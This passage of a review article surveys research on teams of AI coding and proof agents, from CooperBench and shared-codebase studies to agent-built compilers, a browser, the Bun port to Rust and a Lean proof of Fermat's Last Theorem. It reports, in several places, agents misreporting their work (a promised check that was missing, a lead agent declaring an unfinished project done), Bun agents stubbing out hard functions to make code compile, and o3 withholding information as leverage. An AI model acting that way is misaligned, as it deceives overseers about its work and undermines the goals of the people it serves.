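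The model predicts actual success rates less well. It explains 37% of their variation in the published version, down from 51% in the preprint. A much simpler version using only ability, tools and number of agents explains 36%, so the measurements of coordination add almost nothing. The held-back configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest, and predicting success rates on a new benchmark was much harder. Kim and colleagues now describe their threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. A designer could get much of the benefit by running a single agent on a sample of tasks and checking whether the work can be divided.

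### Newer models and longer tasks

The researchers tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. The statistical model recommended a hybrid team each time, predicting a score of 56%, but hybrid teams scored only 39% to 44% and were never the best choice. The threshold predicted the results better. GPT-5.2, whose solo score of 45% was right at the threshold, reached only 48% in its best team. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 36% alone to 50% in its best team, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34% to 48%.

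All three are now old. Stronger models will score above 45% on any fixed benchmark, where teams will then add less. But people also give stronger models harder work, and a single agent may again fail at most of it. This may reconcile the study's two messages. In their post about the preprint, Kim and Liu wrote that smarter models "don't replace the need for multi-agent systems, they accelerate it", whereas the journal article's title says that capable models can outgrow collaboration. Better models may also coordinate better, which would raise the 45% threshold.

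Long tasks change the comparison more fundamentally. On a task of 4,800 tokens, a single agent can see everything it has done, while teammates have to compress what they know into messages. An agent that needs 20 million tokens loses this advantage, because it has to write notes for itself and reread files it no longer remembers, much as a team would. Splitting such a task may add little overhead, provided the parts are fairly separate. Kim and colleagues note that they didn't test long tasks, so their results provide little evidence about projects such as a compiler or the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They also measured success but not finishing time, and finishing sooner is often the main reason to use a team.

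### Complexity and human groups

In the human experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues, which varied difficulty much more carefully, groups were more efficient than the best individuals only on complex problems. In the first phase, 1,200 people worked alone on room-assignment problems. In the second, 197 groups of three and 237 individuals each did five more, at five levels of complexity, with ten minutes for each. A simple problem had six students, four rooms and two constraints, such as "B and E must be neighbors". A complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. The researchers compared each group with three people who had worked separately. They used first-phase results to identify which of the three was likely to score highest, finish fastest or be most efficient.

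At every level of complexity, groups scored higher than a randomly chosen individual but slightly lower than the highest scorer. Efficiency was score divided by time. On the most complex problems, groups were as fast as the fastest individual.

Timestamps show that the groups' advantage came from speed. They found their first solution sooner at every level of complexity, and on complex problems they also reached their best solution sooner. They then spent longer trying alternatives and agreeing to submit, but this extra time stayed about the same as complexity rose, while the time saved grew. About 14% of the time, groups failed to submit the best solution they had found, compared with 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. Software could easily prevent this in an agent team by saving the best solution so far.

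These groups did not work on a fixed budget, however. Three people who finish as fast as one person have used three times as much labour. By the standard that Kim and colleagues applied to agents, the groups would have needed to be about three times as fast as one person to be equally efficient. Part of the apparent difference between people and agents therefore comes from measuring elapsed time in one study and total computation in the other.

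The effect of complexity also depends on how people collaborate. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave versions of the same problem to 85 students, some alone and some in groups of three on a video call. On simple problems, groups scored 100% of the maximum and individuals 94%. On harder ones, groups scored 90% and individuals 94%, a difference just short of significance. This reverses the earlier pattern. One likely reason is that only one member of each group shared the screen, whereas members of the earlier groups could move different students at the same time. The experiment was small, with seven groups at each level, and its harder problems had just eight students and eight constraints.

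*The Task Space* gives the broadest evidence on people. It tested 1,231 participants on 20 tasks, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual on 19 tasks but the best individual on only five. Greater complexity helped groups with room assignment, as before, but hurt them in a Whac-a-Mole game. Groups tended to do better when a task had answers that members could check, called for creative ideas or could be split into separate parts.

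Divisible work thus favors teams of both people and agents, and complexity alone doesn't reliably predict whether either kind of team will help. Kim and colleagues gave Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), yet teams did far better than single agents on Finance Agent and far worse on PlanCraft. Complex room assignments are hard for people partly because nobody can keep 18 students and 18 constraints in mind. An agent can hold them all in its context window and write a short program to search for the best arrangement, so it needs a team much less.

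Agent teams may also benefit less than human teams from answers that can be checked. In a human group, one person who finds the right answer can often convince the others, which helps if they would not have found it themselves. On SWE-bench Verified, a single agent can test its own code and try again when the tests fail. Teams had the same tools, and none of the four team arrangements outperformed the single agent on average.

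## Coding agents sharing one codebase

In the experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a whole team worked on a single fix. Engineers more often build different features of the same program at the same time. Each works on a private copy and then merges the changes into the shared version, where changes that are each correct on their own can still be incompatible.

### How two working features break each other

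Suppose an online shop's program has a function that returns an order's total in dollars. One programmer changes it to return cents, which avoids rounding errors, and updates all the code that uses it. Meanwhile, another programmer writes a feature that gives free shipping when the function returns 50 or more. Both changes pass their tests. Because the programmers edited different lines, Git, the standard tool for merging code, combines their work without reporting a problem, and the shop starts shipping every order of 50 cents or more for free.

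Either programmer would have prevented this by telling the other "I'm changing the total to cents" or "I'm writing something that needs the total in dollars". If they had edited the same lines, Git would have reported a merge conflict. Somebody would have had to choose between the two edits, which is a nuisance, but the programmers would have known about the problem.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) tested how well agents handle this kind of work, using 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two features that can coexist but involve overlapping code. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. Two agents got one feature each, worked on separate virtual machines and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the results, used a small model to resolve trivial conflicts such as formatting differences, and ran the tests for both features.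 For comparison, a single agent implemented both.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a little over half as many tasks as one agent did. In the conference version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs running the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could implement its own feature alone. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten, so dividing the work does not make failure inevitable.

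Larger groups did worse on 46 of the tasks, with success falling from 68.6% for two agents to 46.5% for three and 30% for four. Presumably each extra agent brought an extra feature, so some decline was inevitable. But if every agent had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have fallen only to 57% for three agents and 47% for four. Brooks's point about the growing number of communication paths would suggest a steeper decline like the one observed.

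### Why talking did not help

Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs by hand. The most common cause of failure, at 42%, was a wrong belief about the partner, where one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In one run, agent A was adding support for GUIDs, a type of identifier, and warned agent B not to add it too. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's part. The merged program kept B's version, which was wrong, and A's tests failed. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) comments that a person would be unlikely to do this, because overwriting a colleague's code after such a warning would be insulting.

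Broken commitments accounted for 32%. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 that would run before anything else, and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing after the merge. Its partner had relied on the report and could not inspect the other machine. The remaining 26% were communication failures. In one case, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

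Agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, yet GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time both with and without them. The messages did prevent merge conflicts. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs solved 20% of tasks when they could talk and 14% when they couldn't. But when the software kept both agents' lines wherever they conflicted, both figures rose to about 27%, so a simple merging rule could do much of what the agents achieved by talking.

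The agents mainly discussed where to edit, but they also needed to agree on what the code should do. One pair worked on Jinja, a template library with a filter that groups items, for example users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option, off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different groups. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same function definition. The agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in total, and agreed on who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 also added agent 1's option, but reported that it was on by default. Agent 1 only needed to tell agent 2 to leave the option off, but nobody noticed the mistake and the pair failed.

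The agents may have concentrated on line numbers partly because the prompt emphasised them. The researchers told the agents that they "must prevent any merge conflicts" and should share exact line ranges, but didn't ask them to agree on defaults or on what functions return.

### Newer models

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on models from 2026. In the complementary tasks, two agents have to agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary. In the contradictory tasks, both agents have to change the same code. For example, one agent might have to make a list sort ignore capitalization while the other makes it sort in descending order, so both rewrite the same line. A single program can satisfy both requests, but simply combining two correct solutions won't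 produce it.

The table shows the percentage of tasks on which the final program met both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 tasks. The open models, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash, attempted 155 tasks in each of two agent programs.

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
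| One agent with both tasks | 62 | 86 | 60 | 72 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54 | 77 | 60 | 71 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16 | 57 | 19 | 53 |
| In parallel, aware but unable to talk | 26 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20 | 63 | 24 | 66 |
| In parallel, with messages and the partner's task | 56 | 83 | 48 | 71 |

Opus 4.8 is much newer than the models in CooperBench, but it still lost most of its successes on contradictory tasks when its agents worked in parallel. Being able to send messages helped little, even though 88% of the conversations on these tasks dealt with the code in dispute. Agents mostly checked for messages when they started and finished. They left about a third of them unread, and read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. Better software could deliver messages promptly, but that probably isn't enough, since CooperBench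 delivered every message at the partner's next step and its pairs still failed.

Giving each agent the full text of its partner's task made far more difference. On contradictory tasks, the agents then settled who would own the disputed code in 85% of conversations. Runs with an agreed owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for the rest. In 15% of conversations, however, one agent did both tasks while the other withdrew, which amounts to using a single agent.

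Taking turns also worked well and used about as many tokens as working in parallel, but it was slower. The second agent sometimes overwrote the first one's code. Surprisingly, this happened in 30% of handovers when the second agent could see the edit history, compared with 15% when it couldn't. The transcripts suggest that the second agent mistook the first one's changes for failed attempts at its own task.

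Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that collide, so their results don't show how often agents collide in practice. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) gives some idea by replaying merges of real pull requests, which are proposals to merge a set of changes into the shared program. Pull requests from instances of the same agent conflicted 19.8% of the time. This figure leaves out silent failures like the one with the shipping rule.

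### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Experiments in which pairs of agents build small features can't show how a large group organises itself over a whole project. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on swarms of 10 to 80 agents. Each swarm had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic told some swarms only to form teams, told others which teams to form (such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing), and in the rest put one agent in charge as chief executive.

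Anthropic used two measures of coordination. The merged share is the fraction of pull requests merged into the main program by the end. Code sharing is the proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, with more weight on files the agent contributed more to. Suppose an agent wrote 900 lines of one 1,000-line file and 100 lines of another 1,000-line file. Others wrote 10% of the first file and 90% of the second, so the agent's score is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. A score of 0 means no other agent contributed to its files.

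The oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files. Their swarms of 80 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged a high share of its pull requests with relatively high code sharing.

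Anthropic treats keeping to separate files as a way of avoiding the problem, which seems a little harsh, because human teams often give each module an owner so that people don't have to coordinate every edit. Whether separating the files was a good choice here depends on whether the parts fitted together, which neither measure captures. The games were bad under all three arrangements. They did not run at human speed, had incomprehensible interfaces and were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste in games. If that is right, better coordination alone would not have made the games good, and the experiment can't show how valuable Sonnet 5's teamwork is.

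### When helping costs nothing

Agents in these experiments had to balance helping a colleague against their own work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removed this tension. Ten copies of a model played 20 rounds. Each started with some of 100 pieces of information and always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. A public directory listed who held what. An agent could ask for a piece, and the holder could send a copy without limit or charge while keeping its own. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. The obvious best policy was to ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit each task when it is complete. A simple program that did this completed 204 tasks on average.

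Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that total and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 65%. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17%, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered all requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could work out what to request and when to submit. When software made the requests and o3 only answered them, it reached 15%.

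Some of this was deliberate. In 39% of its private reasoning steps, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, although the game had no trading. In one step, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 never reasoned this way. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output, and spelling out the three-step policy raised it by 83%.

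The evidence that o3-mini withholds is weaker. Yadav and colleagues also class it as a model that withholds because it reached only 17% when software made the requests, but it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. The automatic requests went to every holder of every missing piece in every round, and may have overwhelmed it.

Across the eight models, general capability was almost uncorrelated with group performance (r = 0.16). Eight models are too few to rule out a relationship, and all of them date from 2025. The experiment does show that a capable model can fail to help even when it is instructed to and helping carries no penalty.

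### Ability, training or a cleaner division of work

General ability helps up to a point. In CooperBench, the models that did best alone also did best in pairs, and Anthropic's newer models merged far more of their work than its older ones. But greater ability hasn't closed the performance gap between one agent and two, which in CooperBench was two percentage points for the weakest model and 20 for GPT-5. Opus 4.8 lost as much on contradictory tasks as the small open models did. Sonnet 5, the best at sharing code, is from Anthropic's mid-sized line, not its most powerful one. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence, and the evidence mostly supports this.

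According to Stanford HAI, the CooperBench researchers believe that better prompts won't solve the problem and that developers will have to reward coordination in training. This is plausible, because developers have mostly trained models to finish tasks alone. But none of these experiments tested such training. The large effects of a small bonus, or of seeing a partner's task, suggest that models already have much of the necessary skill but don't use it reliably, so training might work quite quickly.

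The best-tested remedy is to divide the work so that agents rarely have to negotiate. In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) had a lead agent map the dependencies between parts of a program and assign each part only when everything it needed was ready. Files that depended heavily on each other went to the same agent. Each agent worked in its own copy of the code, ran tests before submitting and resolved any conflicts its changes caused. The agents exchanged structured assignments and code changes instead of chatting.

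With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the average score for building Python libraries from 53.1% to 59.1%, and for reproducing research papers from 57.2% to 63.3%. MiniMax 2.5 gained much more on the papers, rising from 10.5% to 36.1%. The teams used more computing, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because doubling the single agent's step limit brought little improvement and sometimes made it worse. On the libraries, however, the Claude team cost about four times as much as the single agent and took more than twice as long.

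*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that designers should schedule agents in advance instead of warning them when their edits overlap. Such warnings help people, who work over hours, but an agent may finish before the warning arrives. A schedule works only if it is based on a correct prediction of which code each agent will touch and the agents keep to that code.

Dividing work cleanly also requires someone who knows about all of it. When Mediratta and colleagues gave both tasks to a lead agent running on Opus 4.8 and made it delegate them, the lead succeeded on 58% of contradictory tasks and 77% of complementary ones, close to a single agent's results. In a large company, though, hundreds of developers may give their agents tasks that no lead agent sees. The nearest substitute may be to publish every agent's task where the others can find it. Each agent would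 need to read only the tasks that concern the code it is about to change.

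## Large programs written by agent teams

In early 2026, 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler without a lead agent or direct messages, even though two agents often fail to combine two small features. They managed this mainly because the work came in pieces that each agent could finish and check alone. When the work could no longer be divided this way, they got stuck.

### A compiler without a manager

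*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set out to have AI agents write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote the compiler in Rust, another programming language. They took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, using 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. The project cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session.

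A short script ran each agent in an endless loop. It started each session with a standard prompt telling the agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work and decide what to do next. When a session ended, the script started another in a clean environment. Agents kept no memory between sessions, so they left notes in shared files about the state of the project and the approaches that had failed. One agent accidentally ended its loop by running a command that killed the script.

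To claim a task, an agent wrote a file with a name like "parse_if_statement.txt" to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git accepted only the first claim, and the other agent had to pick another task. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program, merged in the others' changes, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could resolve them.

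Nobody assigned tasks. Agents usually took whichever problem seemed most obvious, and they didn't discuss the architecture. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the first major set of changes laid out the whole basic structure, the one university courses teach. He recognised it immediately. Every copy of the model presumably learned this structure in training, so an agent starting with no context could guess where a new piece belonged. Shared training may have replaced much of the discussion that a human team needs before dividing the work.

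### When all 16 agents fixed the same bug

At first, the work was easy to divide. The compiler failed hundreds of separate tests, and each agent picked a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different open-source program, such as the SQLite database, and fixed whatever prevented it from compiling.

The kernel was different because it was one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

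Carlini got them moving again with GCC, an established C compiler that already compiles the kernel correctly. C compilers follow common rules about how compiled files work together, so a kernel can contain some files from one compiler and some from another. Carlini's new test program worked like this:

1. It chose a small random set of the kernel's files for the agents' compiler and had GCC compile all the others.
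2. It combined the files into one kernel and checked whether the kernel worked.
3. If it worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files well enough, and the bug had to be elsewhere.
4. If it didn't, at least one of those files was to blame. The program gave some of them back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the search.

Suppose an agent's set has 64 files and the agents' compiler miscompiles one of them. The agent can find the bad file in six tests by giving half of the remaining suspect files back to GCC each time. Another agent, with a different random set, is probably working on a different bug. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents later had to search for bad pairs too.

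In terms of Amdahl's law, almost none of the kernel work could run in parallel before this change, and most of it could afterwards. The agents were no smarter and still didn't talk to each other. But Carlini, not the agents, noticed the problem and found the solution. The solution also requires a trustworthy program that already does the same job, as GCC did here, and a team building something new doesn't have one.

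### How good the compiler was

Carlini also gave some agents permanent jobs. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler faster, and one worked on the speed of the programs the compiler produced. Another criticised the design from a Rust developer's point of view and restructured the code, and another wrote documentation. Unlike a persona alone, these roles gave each agent different work. Carlini didn't run the project without the roles, so nobody knows how much they helped.

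The finished compiler could build Linux for three families of processors, along with the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom. However, the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. It still needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that step took up over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke existing functions. Carlini added stricter automatic tests and tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, but only partly succeeded.

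Lattner compared the compiler to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He found nothing novel in it. Several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests instead of solving the general problem, so he doubted that the compiler would work well on programs unlike those in its test suite.

John Regehr (2026), whose research group develops tools for testing compilers, tested this with randomly generated programs. In earlier tests by others, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one of the group's tools and 5 of 101 from another. Regehr found 11 bugs, mostly the kind that people make when they haven't read the C standard carefully. For example, negating the unsigned number 8 should give 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat the result as −8.

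Regehr asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix each bug, giving it only a short program that triggered the bug and good compilers for comparison. After the 11 fixes, about 200,000 new programs from each tool revealed no more errors. So the design was less tied to its tests than Lattner feared, at least for the part of C that these tools cover. Regehr still thinks that people who work on production compilers wouldn't consider the compiler even a useful prototype. To fix these bugs, the 16 agents had needed a better test rather than more agents.

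The tendency to break old features may also be avoidable. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another C compiler, which agents wrote from scratch in about five days. These agents could delegate parts of their work to others, up to five levels deep, and produced about 220,000 lines of Rust in 1,019 episodes. When one of them accidentally added 74,107 lines of machine-generated output, the agent above it removed them three seconds later. Repeated checks on the same 100 random programs showed that repaired features still worked after a later revision, though the sample was small.

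### A browser built by planners and workers

Cursor, a company that sells AI programming tools, used far more agents to build a web browser. Its engineer Wilson Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the project began much like Carlini's, with agents that had equal status and chose their own tasks. But twenty agents got about as much done as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for each other.

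The locks probably explain much of the difference. Carlini's agents locked each task by creating a separate file for it, so they got in each other's way only if they wanted the same task. Cursor's agents all had to update a single shared file, and an agent that failed to release its lock held up all the others. Building a browser also offers fewer obvious next steps than working through a list of failing tests. Cursor's agents avoided the hard problems and made small, safe changes, and no agent took responsibility for making a whole feature work.

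Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner wrote a plan, a lead agent handed out the tasks and a judge decided whether to start another round, but no round could end until its slowest worker finished. In the next, the lead agent also did the planning. It soon began doing the work itself, created too few tasks and announced that the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin thinks it had too many jobs.

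The final design was a tree, with a main planner that divided the project into areas and could create a planner for each, which could divide its area further. Planners wrote no code. Each worker took one task, worked on its own copy of the program and never communicated with other workers. When it finished, it sent its planner a report on what it had done, any concerns and any departures from the instructions. This design is close to Brooks's solution for large human teams, in which only a few people need to coordinate with one another.

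Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked everyone's work and resolved conflicts before merging. Work piled up because there was one integrator for hundreds of workers, and Lin removed the role because workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Requiring every change to be free of errors also caused delays. A single typo could halt the project while many agents tried to fix it and overwrote each other's changes, much as Carlini's agents had done with the kernel. Lin then allowed small errors, which other agents soon fixed. The number of errors stayed low and steady, but the program would need a final cleanup before release.

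Lin told the programmer Simon Willison that about 2,000 agents were working at the peak and that most of their changes didn't conflict (Willison, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. The browser could display Wikipedia and CNN, but slowly and without JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. One agent needed a JavaScript engine before the others had finished theirs, so it added an existing one as a stopgap, as a human engineer might. Lin never meant the browser for everyday use, and Goldman calls it buggy and incomplete (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, 2026).

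It's hard to say how much of this required a team. In *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026), Willison describes a developer who was so annoyed by the publicity that they built a browser with a single agent. After three days, the browser had 20,000 lines of code and could display ordinary web pages quite well. Cursor's agents wrote about 80 times as much code and attempted many more features, so the two projects aren't equivalent. But the developer could guide the single agent throughout, whereas Lin could only stop a run or let it continue, and such guidance may substitute for many extra agents.

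### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project with a much clearer goal. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, in a language called Zig. Bun kept crashing and leaking memory because of mistakes that Rust's compiler would catch or prevent. Sumner estimated that three engineers would have needed about a year to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig by hand. In May 2026, about 64 agents, mostly running on an early version of Claude Fable 5, translated them in 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Anthropic owns Bun, so it has an interest in the result.

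Three engineers would put in about 700 working days in a year, roughly the same as 64 agents running for 11 days. If Sumner's estimate is right, an agent did roughly as much in a day as an engineer would have. The project finished about 30 times sooner mainly because far more agents than engineers worked in parallel, and also because the agents worked through nights and weekends.

Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, agents began using Git commands that hid or erased each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the program.

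For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught some serious bugs, including one that would have made the program free a piece of memory that was still in use and then free it again.

Once all the files were in Rust, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up much as Carlini's agents had divided the failing tests. Bun's own tests came next. They were written in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions, and they made over a million checks. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

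Sumner merged the port when every test passed, but 19 new bugs got through. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line performed an operation and checked its result. In Zig the operation always runs, but the Rust equivalent of the line is omitted from the version users get. The writer, both reviewers and the tests all missed this. Copies with shared blind spots would be expected to make such mistakes, although two human reviewers could easily have missed it too.

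### What people supplied

| Project | Agents at once | How agents got their tasks | How they could tell whether the work was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Chose and claimed them | Test suites, then comparison with GCC |
| Browser | About 2,000 at peak | From planners | Web standards, reference images, Rust's compiler |
| Bun port | About 64 | From workflows that Sumner directed | The Zig version, Rust's compiler, Bun's tests |

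In all three projects, the agents wrote nearly all the code, found and fixed most of the bugs and merged their own work. People chose the goal and provided most of the ways to check the results. Carlini spent more effort on the tests and the agents' working environment than on anything else. He had to limit what the tests printed because long output filled the agents' context windows. He also had to add an option to run only a small sample of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing.

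People had less influence on the design of the compiler. Carlini asked for a few features, such as support for several processors, and left the details to the agents. Sumner kept Bun's existing architecture, so the agents had little to design. The architecture of Cursor's early browser could not grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original instructions. Those instructions also required agents to implement the web standards without specifying which parts mattered, and the agents spent time on features that few websites use. Lin had to demand reasonable speed explicitly and, in a later run, list the libraries agents weren't allowed to use. He concludes that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

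People also noticed when the process was going wrong. When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones, which technically did what he'd asked. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. A good human team would probably have caught this without its manager's help.

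The projects provide strong evidence that agents can divide the work on a large program, and some evidence that reviewers catch mistakes. They provide little evidence about discussion, because the compiler agents and the browser workers hardly communicated except through code and written notes. No one ran a single agent with the same total budget. One agent in Carlini's loop would have needed about seven months to work as many hours as the 16 agents did in two weeks. It might have produced a similar compiler, or even a more consistent one.

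### Deciding what to build and looking after it

None of these teams had to work out what its users needed, because the C standard, the web standards and the old version of Bun already defined what each program should do. Lattner points out that no tests exist for an idea nobody has had yet, and he expects design to matter more as writing code gets easier. He also asks who will maintain all this software.

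Bun gives the best evidence so far on maintenance, and it is mixed. Sumner merged the port on May 14 and promised a stable release for July 7, but it came out on August 20. During the wait, agents proposed changes faster than anyone merged them. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Tom Lockwood (2026) counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's bot on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. By mid-August, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests in all, Piirainen reports in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. In the previous month, the bot had made 15,800 commits (saved sets of changes) and Sumner 790. Adding agents doesn't help much if people still have to decide which changes to merge.

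Still, the port worked. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, had used it since June, and Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy (Willison, *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, 2026). The August release also fixed over 2,900 issues and added many features (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, *Bun 1.4*, 2026), so the port can't account for the whole delay. A release in October fixed another 166 issues and added a tool for checking TypeScript code (Sumner, *Bun v1.4.3*, 2026).

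Five months is still short for a program that people may use for decades. Bun's maintainers also had an unusual advantage, because the Rust code closely follows the Zig code they already knew, and they could understand it without having written it. Nobody knows Carlini's compiler that well. Regehr, who found 11 of its bugs and had another agent fix them, writes that he doesn't care to try to understand it.

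## A formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 1,000 agents

Bun's tests made over a million checks and still missed 19 bugs. Mathematicians can use a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step of a proof if someone writes it out in enough detail. In August 2026, dozens of AI agents took 11 days to write the first complete proof of this kind for Fermat's Last Theorem. In November, a team of 1,000 agents wrote one in 28.7 hours.

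Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. He had presented an earlier version in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to fix.

### Why formal proofs are easy to divide

Both teams wrote in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A statement in Lean works like a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from other statements. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, so that others can build on a statement before anyone has proved it.

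Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. One agent can prove that B and C imply A while two others prove B and C at the same time. The agents don't have to read each other's proofs because they need only the exact wording of B and C, and Lean checks each part as it arrives. In CooperBench, by contrast, agents often failed because they had to rely on a partner's description of its code.

### The first run and the failures before it

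Anthropic reports that the August team ran on a research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and used about six billion output tokens. The team wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as many as Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. The final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People wrote the one-line goal statement in Lean and gave occasional advice, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", but supplied no other Lean and no mathematics.

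The agents built on existing work, however. They followed a published account of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from human projects, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University group, says the agents also duplicated work. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform that its researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia. Work from the failed attempts makes up about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate.

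### How Prove2Me keeps track of the work

Prove2Me (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) maintains a graph of statements, linking each one to the smaller statements that its proof relies on. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can extend the graph by submitting a "proof-sketch", which proves the statement assuming that certain others are true. Those others become separate tasks, and once agents have proved them all, the platform automatically marks the original as proved. An agent with no memory of the project can look up which statements are ready to work on.

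The platform also keeps statements and proofs in separate files. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file means rechecking everything that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Earlier swarms of agents therefore sent their changes through a single merge queue, which became a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did. On Prove2Me, nobody can edit a published statement, so a new proof can't break anyone else's work. The same rule would have prevented the free-shipping bug, because the programmer who wanted order totals in cents would have had to add a new function instead of changing the dollar version.

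Finally, each statement has a description in ordinary language, which agents can search before writing their own version. Otherwise, two agents may formalise the same lemma (an intermediate theorem) in incompatible ways, so neither can use the other's proof. For the most important lemmas, Prove2Me also has "milestones", an ordered list that links each lemma to one agreed formal version.

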